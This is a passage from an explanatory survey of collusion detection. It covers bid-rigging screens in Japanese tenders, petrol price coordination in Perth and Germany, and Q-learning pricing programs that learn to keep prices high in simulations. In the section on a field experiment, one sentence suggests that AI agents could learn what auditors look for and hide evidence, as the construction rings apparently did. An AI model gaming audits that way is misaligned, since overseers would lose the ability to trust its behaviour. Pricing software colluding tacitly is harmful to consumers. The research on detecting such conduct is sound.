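Most tenders end after one round, so they provide no second bids to compare. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) found another suspicious pattern, visible in a single round, in which surprisingly few losing bids fall just above the winning bid. Their data, described in detail in the 2021 manuscript by Chassang and colleagues, cover about 78,000 national and 7,100 municipal tenders in Japan.

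Suppose a firm bids 95 million yen in each of 1,000 similar tenders, wins 250 of them, and would spend 85 million on each job. By bidding 95.5 million instead, it might lose 15 of those contracts if rivals' bids are often just above its own, but only one if there is a gap above the winning bids.

| | Contracts won | Revenue (million yen) | Profit (million yen) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bid 95 million | 250 | 23,750 | 2,500 |
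| Bid 95.5 million, rivals close behind | 235 | 22,443 | 2,468 |
| Bid 95.5 million, gap above the winning bid | 249 | 23,780 | 2,615 |

The firm is right to stay at 95 million yen if its rivals' bids are close behind. When there is a gap between its bid and theirs, staying there gives up 115 million yen and barely reduces the risk of losing. A firm that maximised its own profit in each tender would raise its bid, so the gap would not last.

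This conclusion does not depend on knowing the firm's costs. Let P be its chance of winning at its present bid b, P′ its chance at a higher bid b′, and c its cost. If the present bid is best, then (b − c)P ≥ (b′ − c)P′, which can be rearranged as

**bP − b′P′ ≥ c(P − P′).**

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because costs are not negative and raising a bid cannot improve the chance of winning. So under competitive bidding, raising a bid cannot increase expected revenue. In the example, raising the bid increases expected revenue from 23,750 million to 23,780 million, so the bidding cannot be competitive, whatever the bidder's costs are.

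A firm can also miss out on profit by not bidding lower. In the city of Tsuchiura, bidding 2 per cent less would have raised a firm's average chance of winning from 22.6 to 66.2 per cent. A firm that bid 95 million yen and had costs of 85 million would have increased its expected profit per tender from about 2.3 million yen to 5.4 million. Very high costs could explain why a firm did not cut its bid, but they would give it even more reason to raise the bid. Chassang and colleagues combined both tests and assumed that firms earned at least 2.5 per cent over cost. They concluded that at most 40 per cent of bids in Tsuchiura were competitive.

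When they pooled all the municipal or all the national tenders, however, considering small bid increases alone exposed very little. The pooled data probably mix honest tenders with rigged ones, and the honest ones partly fill the gap. Most of the power to detect rigging in these data comes from also considering bid cuts.

The gap is puzzling even in a ring, because the designated winner could also have bid higher and still won. Cover bidders may bid well above the winner to avoid winning by accident. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) offers another explanation, based on a ring in the town of Kumatori. The designated winner can vary its bid at random and keep it secret from its partners, so that a partner that wants to steal the contract does not know how low to bid. The gap arises because the cover bidders then have to bid above every price the winner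 might choose.

### Innocent explanations

If rounded bids caused the gap, it should appear at all price levels, but it is much weaker among bids below 80 per cent of the ceiling, where collusion is less likely. It also disappeared in three of the four prosecuted rings after the commission began investigating. The exception was the concrete ring, whose members at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding.

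The gap also doesn't seem to come from firms bidding low in the hope of renegotiating the price later. In these contracts, payment for extra work was proportional to the original bid, so a higher bid would have increased that payment too. The gap appeared even in contracts whose price was never renegotiated.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. The missing-bid test assumes that winning a contract does not change a firm's future costs. If a firm learns from doing the work, it may accept a low price now to reduce its costs later. Failing the test shows that firms did not maximise their profit in each tender separately, but not why they didn't.

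When firms take turns winning contracts, the pattern is especially easy to mistake for collusion. A firm with a full order book may have to pay overtime or hire machinery to take on another job, so it bids high until it has finished some of its work. Competing firms can then appear to rotate contracts. One firm may also win repeatedly only because it is the closest to the site.

Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022) separate these cases in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* by comparing narrow winners with narrow losers. If firms compete, those with lower costs should win more often overall, but luck decides the winner when bids are almost equal. Narrow winners and narrow losers should therefore be equally likely to have held the contract before. This was roughly true of the Ohio dairies away from Cincinnati. Around the city, where dairies colluded, about three quarters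 of narrow winners had held the contract before, compared with about a fifth of narrow losers. In Japan, narrow winners had won less work in the previous 90 days than narrow losers, which suggests that members of a ring were taking turns to win.

### Learning from known rings

A screen is a statistical test that searches prices or bids for signs of collusion. The screens above are based on how competing firms would behave, whereas machine learning uses past cases. Researchers take tenders that they know to be rigged or honest, calculate statistics such as how widely the bids vary, and train a program to tell the two kinds apart.

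This works less well when some bidders are outside the ring. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) explains that their honest bids disturb the pattern, so statistics for the whole tender can miss the ring. In *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021), Imhof and Wallimann calculated the statistics for smaller groups of bidders within each tender. Their programs correctly classified 90 per cent of the collusive and competitive groups in Swiss, Japanese and Italian data. The variance and the evenness of the bids were the most useful clues.

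A method's success in three countries does not prove that a program trained in one will work in another. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* cites Huber and colleagues (2022) as evidence that trained programs can work well in new countries, which would help countries that have few known cartels to train on. But transfer is limited where tender rules or the rings' habits differ, and a program trained on rings that authorities have caught may miss rings that work differently.

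### Why a flag is not proof

Even an accurate screen produces many false alarms if rigged tenders are rare. *A Study of Bid-rigging in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto, 2022) estimates that at least about 3 per cent of tenders in Indonesia were not competitive. If 3 per cent of 10,000 tenders were rigged, and a screen classified 90 per cent of both rigged and honest tenders correctly, it would flag 270 rigged tenders and 970 honest ones.

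| | Rigged | Honest | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenders | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 270 | 970 | 1,240 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 8,730 | 8,760 |

Only 270 of the 1,240 flagged tenders (22 per cent) are rigged. A flag raises the probability of collusion from 3 per cent to 22 per cent, which may justify an investigation but not a penalty. If 37 per cent of all tenders were rigged, 84 per cent of those flagged by the same screen would be rigged.

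Authorities can reduce false alarms by using a stricter screen, but they will miss more rings. A screen that caught only 30 per cent of rigged tenders but flagged just one honest tender in 1,000 would flag 90 rigged tenders and about 10 honest ones. Fewer false alarms are one advantage of tests such as the missing-bid test, which allow for many kinds of honest behaviour before rejecting the hypothesis that firms are competing.

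Chassang and Kawai note that a suspicious bidding pattern often cannot justify legal action by itself. But investigators can use a screen to decide where to look, and the prospect of an investigation gives ring members a reason to confess first.

A buyer who suspects a ring can also change the tender rules without proving that the ring exists. Some Japanese municipalities introduced minimum prices, which limit how far a ring can push prices down to punish a cheat. In tenders that were probably rigged, winning bids then fell and more firms took part. Japan's construction ministry began to score proposals for quality as well as price. Ring members could no longer be sure that their chosen firm would win, and prices fell, although they should have risen if the firms had been competing.

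### When the ring learns the test

A badly designed screen can help a ring. If honest bidding sometimes triggers an investigation, members can use that risk to threaten a firm that wants to leave and compete. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) therefore recommend "safe" tests, which competing firms almost certainly pass once there are enough data. A firm that leaves the ring then has no reason to fear the test. They prove that such tests create no new ways to sustain collusion and can make it impossible in some settings.

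In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) used a test to identify 240 Japanese construction firms with suspicious bids in tenders scored on price and quality. A random subset of the firms received letters explaining the test and their own results.

Their later bids looked less suspicious on that test, but prices did not fall significantly and the quality of proposals did not improve. One would expect both changes if the firms had started to compete. Losing firms bid above the ceiling more often, where they could not win. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms probably kept colluding and hid the evidence. The same problem could undermine audits of AI agents if the agents learn what the auditors look for.

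The letters came without publicity or any sign of imminent legal action. By contrast, in two financial cases, involving dealers on the NASDAQ stock exchange and banks that reported the LIBOR interest rate, suspicious behaviour stopped soon after press reports. The contractors' response also left new evidence, because authorities already treat it as a warning sign when qualified firms stop bidding seriously. To pass the test without bidding above the ceiling, the rings would have had to lower their winning bids, giving up some of their profit from colluding.

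## Petrol stations in Perth and in Germany

Members of a Japanese bidding ring had to agree privately on who would win each contract. Petrol stations may be able to coordinate without meeting, because they can all see the prices their rivals post. Economists have studied two petrol markets, Perth and Germany, where margins rose although nobody has proved an agreement. Employees of oil companies and supermarket chains set the prices in Perth, while many German stations seem to have switched to pricing software.

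### A price list for tomorrow

Perth, in Western Australia, has 1.7 million people. Between 2005 and 2015, BP ran 22 per cent of its petrol stations, Caltex 16 per cent, and the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths 16 and 14 per cent. Independent retailers owned most of the others. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) examined 1.6 million daily prices from 687 stations, covering 2001 to the start of 2015.

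The state government published these prices under a scheme called Fuelwatch, which it introduced in January 2001 to help drivers find cheap petrol. Every station must submit its price for the next day by 2 pm. The government puts all the prices online from 2.30 pm, and from 6 am the next day each station must charge its submitted price for 24 hours.

Suppose BP wants to charge more on Wednesday. It submits the higher price on Tuesday without knowing what its rivals are submitting. They can read BP's price half an hour after the deadline, but they can't respond until Thursday. So a chain that raises its prices alone is more expensive than its rivals for a whole day, and one that undercuts its rivals can attract their customers for a whole day.

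Prices in Perth moved in cycles. Stations raised them by about 11 cents a litre in one jump, then undercut one another a little each day until the next jump. All of them gained from a jump, but each preferred somebody else to go first, and BP took the lead. Between 2004 and 2009, three shocks disrupted the cycle (the arrival of Coles, the American hurricanes of 2005 and the oil price shock of 2008–09), and BP restarted it each time.

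### How BP taught its rivals a weekly pattern

After the last of these shocks, BP spent more than three years moving the market to a fixed weekly pattern.

| Period | BP | Its rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April–July 2009 | Raises prices at all its stations on Wednesdays | Raise theirs on Thursdays |
| August–November 2009 | Keeps to Wednesdays | Caltex switches to Fridays and the others follow |
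| December 2009–February 2010 | Switches to Fridays, then the cycle becomes unstable | Struggle to agree on a day |
| One week in March 2010 | Skips Wednesday and raises prices at 38 stations on Thursday | All three big rivals settle on Thursdays from the next week |
| One week about ten weeks later | Skips Wednesday again | Caltex moves on Thursday, Coles and Woolworths only on Friday |
| Five separate weeks from 2011 | Skips Wednesday | Raise prices on Thursday without BP's lead |
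| From August 2012 | Stops leading and raises prices on Thursdays | Continue with Thursdays |

In most weeks between March 2010 and August 2012, some BP stations still raised their prices a day early, but the number fell from 17 in mid-2010 to ten or fewer in 2012. From 2011, BP also changed which stations went first, so that none of them got a reputation for being expensive.

BP taught its rivals a second rule, to cut prices by exactly 2 cents a day between jumps. It tried this from April to June 2009 and returned to it in March 2010. By January 2012, about nine in ten BP, Coles and Woolworths stations and two thirds of Caltex stations were making 2-cent cuts.

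Under the two rules, each cent that the chains added to Thursday's margin also raised the margin by a cent on every other day of the week. If a station earns a margin of M cents a litre over the wholesale price on Thursday and then makes six daily cuts of 2 cents, it earns M − 12 on the following Wednesday and M − 6 on average over the week. Previously, the chains had kept cutting until the price was close to the wholesale cost.

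BP could set M for the whole market because its rivals copied on Thursday the prices its leading stations had charged on Wednesday. Their median prices were identical in at least 90 per cent of weeks. BP raised its Wednesday margin from 14.2 cents in March 2010 to 17 cents in July 2012. Under the 2-cent rule, this raises the average margin over the week from 8.2 to 11 cents.

When BP stopped leading, Thursday prices became less uniform, but 91 per cent of the big chains' prices were still within 2 cents of the median. A station that was 2 cents too high on Thursday usually cut its price by 4 cents on Friday, which put it back in line. Stations therefore lost little by charging too much, and they were three times as likely to be 1 or 2 cents above the median as below it. Thursday margins rose gradually from 16 to 19 cents by January 2015.

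The average margin across the whole market rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins rose throughout Australia, so the new pattern did not cause all of this increase. Perth's margin rose by 1.00 to 3.49 cents more than margins in other Australian cities, depending on the years Byrne and de Roos compared. That adds between 50 cents and $1.75 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

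### Leadership, signals and punishment

BP led by raising its price first, at the risk of losing customers. At the start, it had little money to lose. In March 2010, a station that kept to the 2-cent rule would have earned 2.2 cents a litre on Wednesday, while a BP station that raised its price a day early earned 14.2 cents on each litre it still sold. The BP station earned more that day if it kept more than about 15 per cent of its usual sales. By July 2012, the margins were 5 and 17 cents, so it had to keep more than 29 per cent to earn more.

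Byrne and de Roos suggest that BP led because it had the most stations and owned the only refinery near Perth, so it may have known more about costs. Keppo and colleagues saw a larger language model take a similar lead when setting prices with a smaller one. Competition authorities usually worry about mergers that make firms more alike, because similar firms have more reason to collude. In Perth, inequality between firms seems to have helped them coordinate, so a merger that creates one dominant firm may also make coordination easier.

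The weeks in which BP skipped Wednesday look like signals or experiments. BP returned to Wednesday immediately after each of the early ones, which suggests that it wasn't choosing its days at random. Byrne and de Roos also found that neither wholesale costs nor wider economic shocks predicted when these weeks occurred. Rivals changed their behaviour immediately after the March 2010 signal. The next one showed that Coles and Woolworths were not yet ready to move on Thursday without BP.

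There is much less evidence of punishment. In *Learning to coordinate*, a discussion of an early draft, Rahman (2016) counted the threat of price wars among the things that coordinated the market. The best candidate for punishment is the instability that began in December 2009, which Byrne and de Roos call a price war between BP and Caltex. BP may have stopped leading in order to punish Caltex for moving to Fridays, or simply because it no longer wanted to charge 10 to 15 per cent more than its rivals for two days every week. Prices alone do not show which motive it had. Once the pattern had settled, the chains followed it so closely that there was little to punish. Economists usually call high prices collusive only if the threat of punishment sustains them, so the evidence for coordination in Perth is stronger than the evidence for collusion in this strict sense.

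The slow and uneven change fits better with firms learning from one another's prices than with an explicit agreement. If all four chains had talked and agreed to change prices on Thursdays, Coles and Woolworths would probably not have waited until Friday in the second week that BP skipped. Byrne and de Roos still cannot rule out that the chains also talked. Green, Marshall and Marx had doubted that firms could reach this kind of understanding without talking, and Perth is perhaps the best evidence that they sometimes can.

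### Who reads the published prices

Fuelwatch lets drivers compare petrol prices before setting out, which should reward the cheapest stations. But only 10 to 15 per cent of shoppers use the website on a given day, while every chain can use it to check every rival station's prices each afternoon. Without Fuelwatch, a chain would have to send people to read hundreds of price signs.

Undercutting is less profitable the sooner rivals notice it. With Fuelwatch, rivals see a price cut before it takes effect and can respond a day later, so the undercutter gets only one day of extra sales.

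Germany accepted the same trade-off in August 2013, although its authorities were already worried about tacit collusion. Stations must report every price change in real time, and drivers can see the prices in apps and navigation systems. At an industry event covered by Forecourt Trader, Jürgen Doetsch estimated that German stations had gone from two price changes a day to 20 or more, and said he did not think margins had fallen. His judgement doesn't establish what margins would have been without the scheme.

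Taking information away from a seller can also backfire. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a petrol market in which several firms shared detailed, frequent price data until an antitrust settlement cut one of them off. Competition then softened. In their explanation, a firm that cannot see its rivals' prices cannot keep adjusting to them, which in effect commits it to its own price and raises margins. A regulator who wants to hinder monitoring therefore has to consider who will still have the data.

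### Finding software in the prices

Germany's real-time data also allowed economists to look for the effects of pricing software, which became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Its developers say the software learns from past prices, sales and costs, and that most customers let it run without human intervention. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) carried out the first field study of how such software affects competition. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred which ones did from patterns in each station's prices.

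Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team tracked four measures of each station's pricing: how many times a day its price changed, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they searched for the week that best divided the station's history into a "before" and an "after". They counted a station as an adopter if the best weeks for at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified.

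That percentage is not persuasive by itself, because a search for the best dividing week can find a break even if nothing important changed. If four breaks fell at random over three years, about a quarter of stations would have two of them within the same four weeks. The timing is better evidence, because random breaks would be spread over the whole period, but most of these fell in the summer of 2017, just when the software came on the market.

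Stations also choose whether to adopt the software. If ambitious managers buy it and would have raised margins anyway, a simple comparison of stations with and without it would overstate the software's effect. Assad and colleagues therefore used the behaviour of the brand, such as Shell or Aral, as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a station adopts the software but should not otherwise affect the station's margin. For example, a brand's head office may subsidise the software for all its stations, whatever their managers are like.

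Suppose 60 per cent of one brand's stations adopt and 10 per cent of another's, and margins rise by half a cent more at the first brand. Dividing that half cent by the difference in adoption, 0.5, gives an effect of 1 cent per adopting station. The calculation is right only if the brands differ in no other way that changes margins. A head office that buys software may also tell its stations to aim for higher margins, and an estimate using this instrument would then include the effect of that instruction. In a January 2021 draft, the team used the quality of local broadband as an alternative instrument and got similar but somewhat larger effects.

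The estimates changed between versions, but the main pattern did not.

| | 2021 draft | Later versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stations that count as adopters | 30% | 20% |
| Average effect of adoption on margins | +9% | +15% |
| Stations without a rival in their postcode | No significant change | Much weaker effect than elsewhere |
| Only some stations in a small market adopt | No change (one of two) | No increase |
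| All stations in a small market adopt | +38% (two stations) | +30% to almost +40% (two or three stations) |

The higher of the later figures comes from Clark and Ershov's summary, and the lower from the announcement of a webinar by Ershov at MSI (2024), a marketing research institute. In the draft, the 38 per cent increase was 3.2 cents a litre.

Software can raise margins without changing how stations compete, for instance by predicting demand better. Stations without rivals should benefit from that too, but they gained little or nothing, which suggests that the software did change how stations competed. The comparison is imperfect because a station that is alone in its postcode may have a rival just across the boundary.

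According to the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the programs. The stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned that undercutting is unprofitable, and so had learned to collude tacitly. They also said they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software firm.

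### Higher margins without punishment

Pricing software could also raise margins in other ways. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, showed that simple pricing programs can raise them even when sellers compete. Their evidence came from online retailers with unequal pricing technology. Of five large sellers of over-the-counter drugs, two could change prices within the hour, one daily and two only weekly.

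For a simple version of their argument, take two stations that each sell 12 − 2m + r thousand litres a day, where m is the station's own margin in cents and r is its rival's. Its profit is m(12 − 2m + r), which is highest when

**m = 3 + r/4.**

If both stations set their margins at the same time, each charges 4 cents over cost. If one can instead respond to the other within minutes, the slower station knows that when it sets a margin of m cents, its rival will set one of 3 + m/4. It therefore expects to sell 15 − 1.75m thousand litres, and its most profitable margin is 15/3.5, or about 4.29 cents.

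| | Slower station | Faster station |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both set margins at the same time | 4.00 cents, €320 a day | 4.00 cents, €320 a day |
| The faster station responds to the slower one | 4.29 cents, €321 a day | 4.07 cents, €332 a day |
| Both charge the monopoly margin | 6.00 cents, €360 a day | 6.00 cents, €360 a day |

Both stations' margins rise, and the faster station gains more. The collusion index is 0.16, yet neither station threatens or punishes the other, and each does only what is most profitable that day. MacKay (2022) argues in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that this is a separate kind of harm, mostly overlooked in the debate about algorithmic collusion.

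Unequal speed alone does not fit the German results well, because it should raise margins even when only one of two stations adopts, and in Germany a single adopter had no effect. Another possible explanation is correlated mistakes, which the 2021 draft mentions, where two programs happen to test higher and lower prices at the same time. In the example, a station that adds a cent alone loses 2,000 litres a day, but it loses only 1,000 if its rival adds a cent at the same moment. A program that does not account for its rival's price therefore estimates that drivers are half as sensitive to price as they really are, and gradually raises its margin to 6 cents, the monopoly level. This would need two programs and some time for testing, so it could explain both the lack of an effect from a single adopter and the delay of a year.

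Managers or head offices could also have caused the delay by spending the year adjusting the software's settings. The data in the draft end in December 2018, which leaves only about six months to observe the higher margins at stations that adopted in mid-2017.

The faster response to price cuts is the strongest sign of something like punishment, but it has other explanations. By the formula above, a station that cares only about today's profit also lowers its margin when its rival does. But such a station would raise its margin when its rival does, too, and the German stations became no quicker to follow increases, which counts in favour of Assad and colleagues' interpretation. A manager could also have set the software never to charge more than the station across the road, and matching every cut in this way would discourage undercutting just as much as if the software had learned to do it.

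Even a price close to the monopoly level does not prove that programs punish price cuts. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved that two sellers can choose pricing algorithms that contain no explicit threats and still reach near-monopoly prices, with neither able to gain by switching algorithms. They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to cover such cases.

It is also unclear whether neighbouring stations in Germany used the same software. If they did, the supplier might have used all its customers' data to help them coordinate, and the programs would not have needed to learn anything about one another. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities find out which software petrol stations use. They also propose testing pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, to find out whether a program responds to price cuts with a strategy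 that protects high prices. The German prices cannot settle that question, but a test can, because the tester can make one seller cut its price and then observe whether the program gives up profit to punish the cut and when it returns to the higher price.

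## Learning algorithms in a simulated market

Early simulations of pricing programs produced high prices. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found them even among programs with no memory, which could not have punished a rival for undercutting. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues were the first to look closely at the strategies behind such prices. They took two programs that had learned by trial and error in a simulated market and forced one to undercut the other. They concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, but other researchers have disputed this ever since.

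### How a Q-learning program sets a price

The programs used Q-learning, a method from 1989 that needs no prior knowledge of the market. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in, called a state, and a column for each action it can take. Here the actions are 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97, and the state is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. The table therefore has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and then choosing the price with the highest Q in each later period.

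After each period, the program updates the one cell it has just used, by a formula that Calvano and colleagues give as

**new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next state).**

The learning rate, α, determines how much each new experience changes the estimate. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and the discount factor, δ, was 0.95.

The market is the two-seller version of Lee's, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period and seller A now charges 1.62, its most profitable undercut among the 15 prices. A earns 0.354 instead of the 0.322 it would have earned at 1.78. Suppose the cell for this move held 6.40, and the highest Q in the next state, where A has just charged 1.62 and its rival 1.78, is 6.18. The update is

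0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.354 + 0.95 × 6.18) = 6.37.

The estimate falls even though the undercut raised A's profit, because the next state is worth less. If A repeated the move often and the next state kept its value, the estimate would settle at 0.354 + 0.95 × 6.18, or 6.22. Charging 1.78 forever is worth 0.322 / (1 − 0.95), or 6.44, so A would go back to 1.78. The program records what the rival did after earlier undercuts only as a low number in one cell, and it does not represent the rival's intentions anywhere.

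A program that always chose the price with the highest Q would never learn about prices that had a low Q at first. The program therefore sometimes picks a price at random, though less often as time passes. In the main experiment, the probability of a random price after t periods was e^(−0.000004t), which is 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and 2 per cent after a million. Through random choices alone, the program visited each cell about 20 times.

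Q-learning reliably finds the best policy when its environment follows fixed rules. Here each program's environment includes another program that is also learning, so no theorem guarantees that either will stop changing its strategy, or that the strategy it ends up with will be good.

### What the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and ended a session once neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods. Sessions lasted from about 400,000 to several million periods. The collusion index measures the share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers obtain. It averaged between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and was 0.85 in the main experiment, before they varied the market.

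| Change to the market | Collusion index |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Random swings in demand, moderate and large | 0.80 and 0.70 |
| One seller's cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Identical goods | above 0.77 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers waited until the programs had finished learning, then forced one to undercut its rival for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 in response. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The undercut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and reduced the undercutter's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average.

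After a small forced price cut, both programs went below the forced price in the next period. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were only drifting back to a resting point.

They also tested programs that could not sustain punishment, either because they had no memory of past prices or because they gave too little weight to future profits to be deterred. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, just below the level at which a grim trigger could sustain the monopoly price, the index dropped to 0.16. Most of that 0.16 may come from the price grid, since sellers who only round the competitive price up to the next available price score about 0.12. Programs without memory also priced close to the competitive level. These results are good evidence that memory and patience mattered in this market, and they don't depend on the forced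 undercut.

### Hundreds of thousands of periods

If a period lasts five minutes, 850,000 periods take about eight years. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) consider this a fatal weakness. They measure a pricing algorithm by the discounted profit it earns from the day the firm starts using it. At a discount factor of 0.95, profit earned after the first 100 periods makes up 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, of the value of a constant stream of profit. By that standard, a firm would gain almost nothing from collusion that begins after half a million periods.

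A firm that changes prices every five minutes would discount each period by far less than 5 per cent. But using such a small discount would not fix the experiment because, as Calvano and colleagues acknowledge, Q-learning works badly when the discount factor is very close to 1.

Their main reply is that firms can train programs in a simulation before using them. To see how much of the learning would carry over, they paired programs from different sessions and let them keep learning. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose again, and the programs settled in less than a tenth of the original time. That was still tens of thousands of periods, and if each period lasts five minutes, 40,000 of them take about four and a half months. The researchers also point out that prices begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that in financial markets a period can be a fraction of a second.

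The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that competitors have to adopt the same algorithm at the same time, with the same settings and list of prices, even though the first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues tried did better. They think firms would need an explicit agreement to synchronise so closely. That may be true, but firms that buy the same product from the same supplier would share many of these settings without an agreement. According to *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), 27 per cent of companies that supply repricing software report that their algorithms are self-learning, but this figure doesn't show how many use anything like Q-learning.

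### High prices by mistake

Programs can also charge high prices because they have not discovered that undercutting is profitable. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin proposed too little exploration as one cause. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2024), their work covers programs that remember too little to make threats. These programs reached competitive prices when they had enough capacity to explore, and high prices when they did not.

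In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, however, the index tended to be highest when exploration was extensive. The programs were also more likely to be playing a best response to each other in those sessions. Too little exploration does not explain that pattern, although it can produce high prices.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes attributed high prices to how little a program learns about prices it did not charge. A Q-learning program updates only its profit estimate for the price it charged. Given the demand for its product and its rival's price, it can also calculate what every other price would have earned and update those estimates too. Asker and colleagues found that short-sighted programs that made these extra updates priced competitively. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza described a related mechanism, in which two programs' estimates become linked because each program's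 profits depend on what the other is trying.

The two brickworks show how this can happen. Each earns 300 a week when both charge 10, and 200 when both charge 8. If only one charges 8, it earns 360 and the other earns 60. Each sets its price with a program that takes no account of future profits and has no data on its rival's price. The program keeps an estimate of the weekly profit from each price and charges the price with the higher estimate. After each week, it moves the estimate for the price it charged 30 per cent of the way towards that week's profit. Both programs start with estimates of 300 for a price of 10 and 250 for a price of 8. In the first week, A charges 8 instead, as an experiment.

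| Week | A charges | B charges | A's estimates afterwards (for 10, for 8) | B's estimates afterwards (for 10, for 8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 300, 283 | 228, 250 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 228, 283 | 228, 283 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 228, 258.1 | 228, 258.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 228, 240.7 | 228, 240.7 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 228, 228.5 | 228, 228.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 228, 219.9 | 228, 219.9 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 249.6, 219.9 | 249.6, 219.9 |

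From week 7 on, both programs charge 10 until one of them experiments again. They return to 10 in the same week because the four-week price war gave them identical estimates. Neither can punish an undercut, because neither sees the other's price. To an observer, however, the sequence looks like an undercut, a retaliation, a price war and a return to cooperation. The undercut also left A with earnings of 1,220 over the first six weeks instead of 1,800.

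Both programs would end up charging 8 if they moved their estimates by 50 per cent instead of 30. If they also updated their estimates for the price they had not charged, as in Asker and colleagues' experiment, they could not stay at 10, because each would calculate that charging 8 would have earned it 360 when its rival charged 10.

Calvano and colleagues answered Asker's group in *Algorithmic Collusion*, attributing the disagreement to how programs explore. Their own programs explore by choosing prices at random. Those in the other study explored mechanically, starting with estimates that were too high and moving on to the next price when the one they tried earned less than estimated. Calvano's group accepts that mechanical exploration can produce spurious collusion, but maintains that programs learn genuine collusion when they explore at random. In 2020, the group had reported that programs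 with very high starting estimates and no random exploration "learn to collude almost perfectly". By the group's later distinction, that collusion was probably spurious.

Linked learning does not explain everything in the 2020 experiment either. If it did, programs without memory should also have kept prices high, and they barely did. But the brickworks example shows that a price cut followed by a price war and a recovery is weak evidence of punishment. Den Boer and colleagues likewise showed that strategies with no reward-and-punishment scheme can produce the pattern Calvano and colleagues observed.

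### What the forced undercut reveals

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, then switched learning off and examined the finished tables. The programs charged an average price of 1.78, like the price in the example above. The paper's index is 0.67 because it is measured by price, and 1.78 is about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. Measured by profit, the index at that price is 0.87, so these programs had learned to price much like the original ones.

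They repeated the forced undercut and got the same result as in 2020. Then they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival cut its price, just as it did after an undercut, and both prices later recovered. Epivent and Lambin had already found that price rises set off price wars in this market.

A human cartel would hardly start a price war because a member charged too much, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede that a rule punishing every departure from the agreed price is possible in theory. The finished tables provide better evidence, because in each of 914 pairs all 225 states eventually led to a single resting point or cycle. Prices would have recovered from any disturbance, so the recovery is not evidence that the programs had responded to an undercut in particular. Calvano and colleagues had noticed the same thing in 92 per cent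 of their sessions, but took it as a sign that the programs reliably restart cooperation.

To test whether punishment made cheating unprofitable, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible plan against each program once it had finished learning. A single undercut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But a seller that planned a whole sequence of prices around its rival's reactions would have earned 17.5 per cent more on average than with its learned strategy. This suggests that prices stayed high because neither program ever tried the more profitable sequences.

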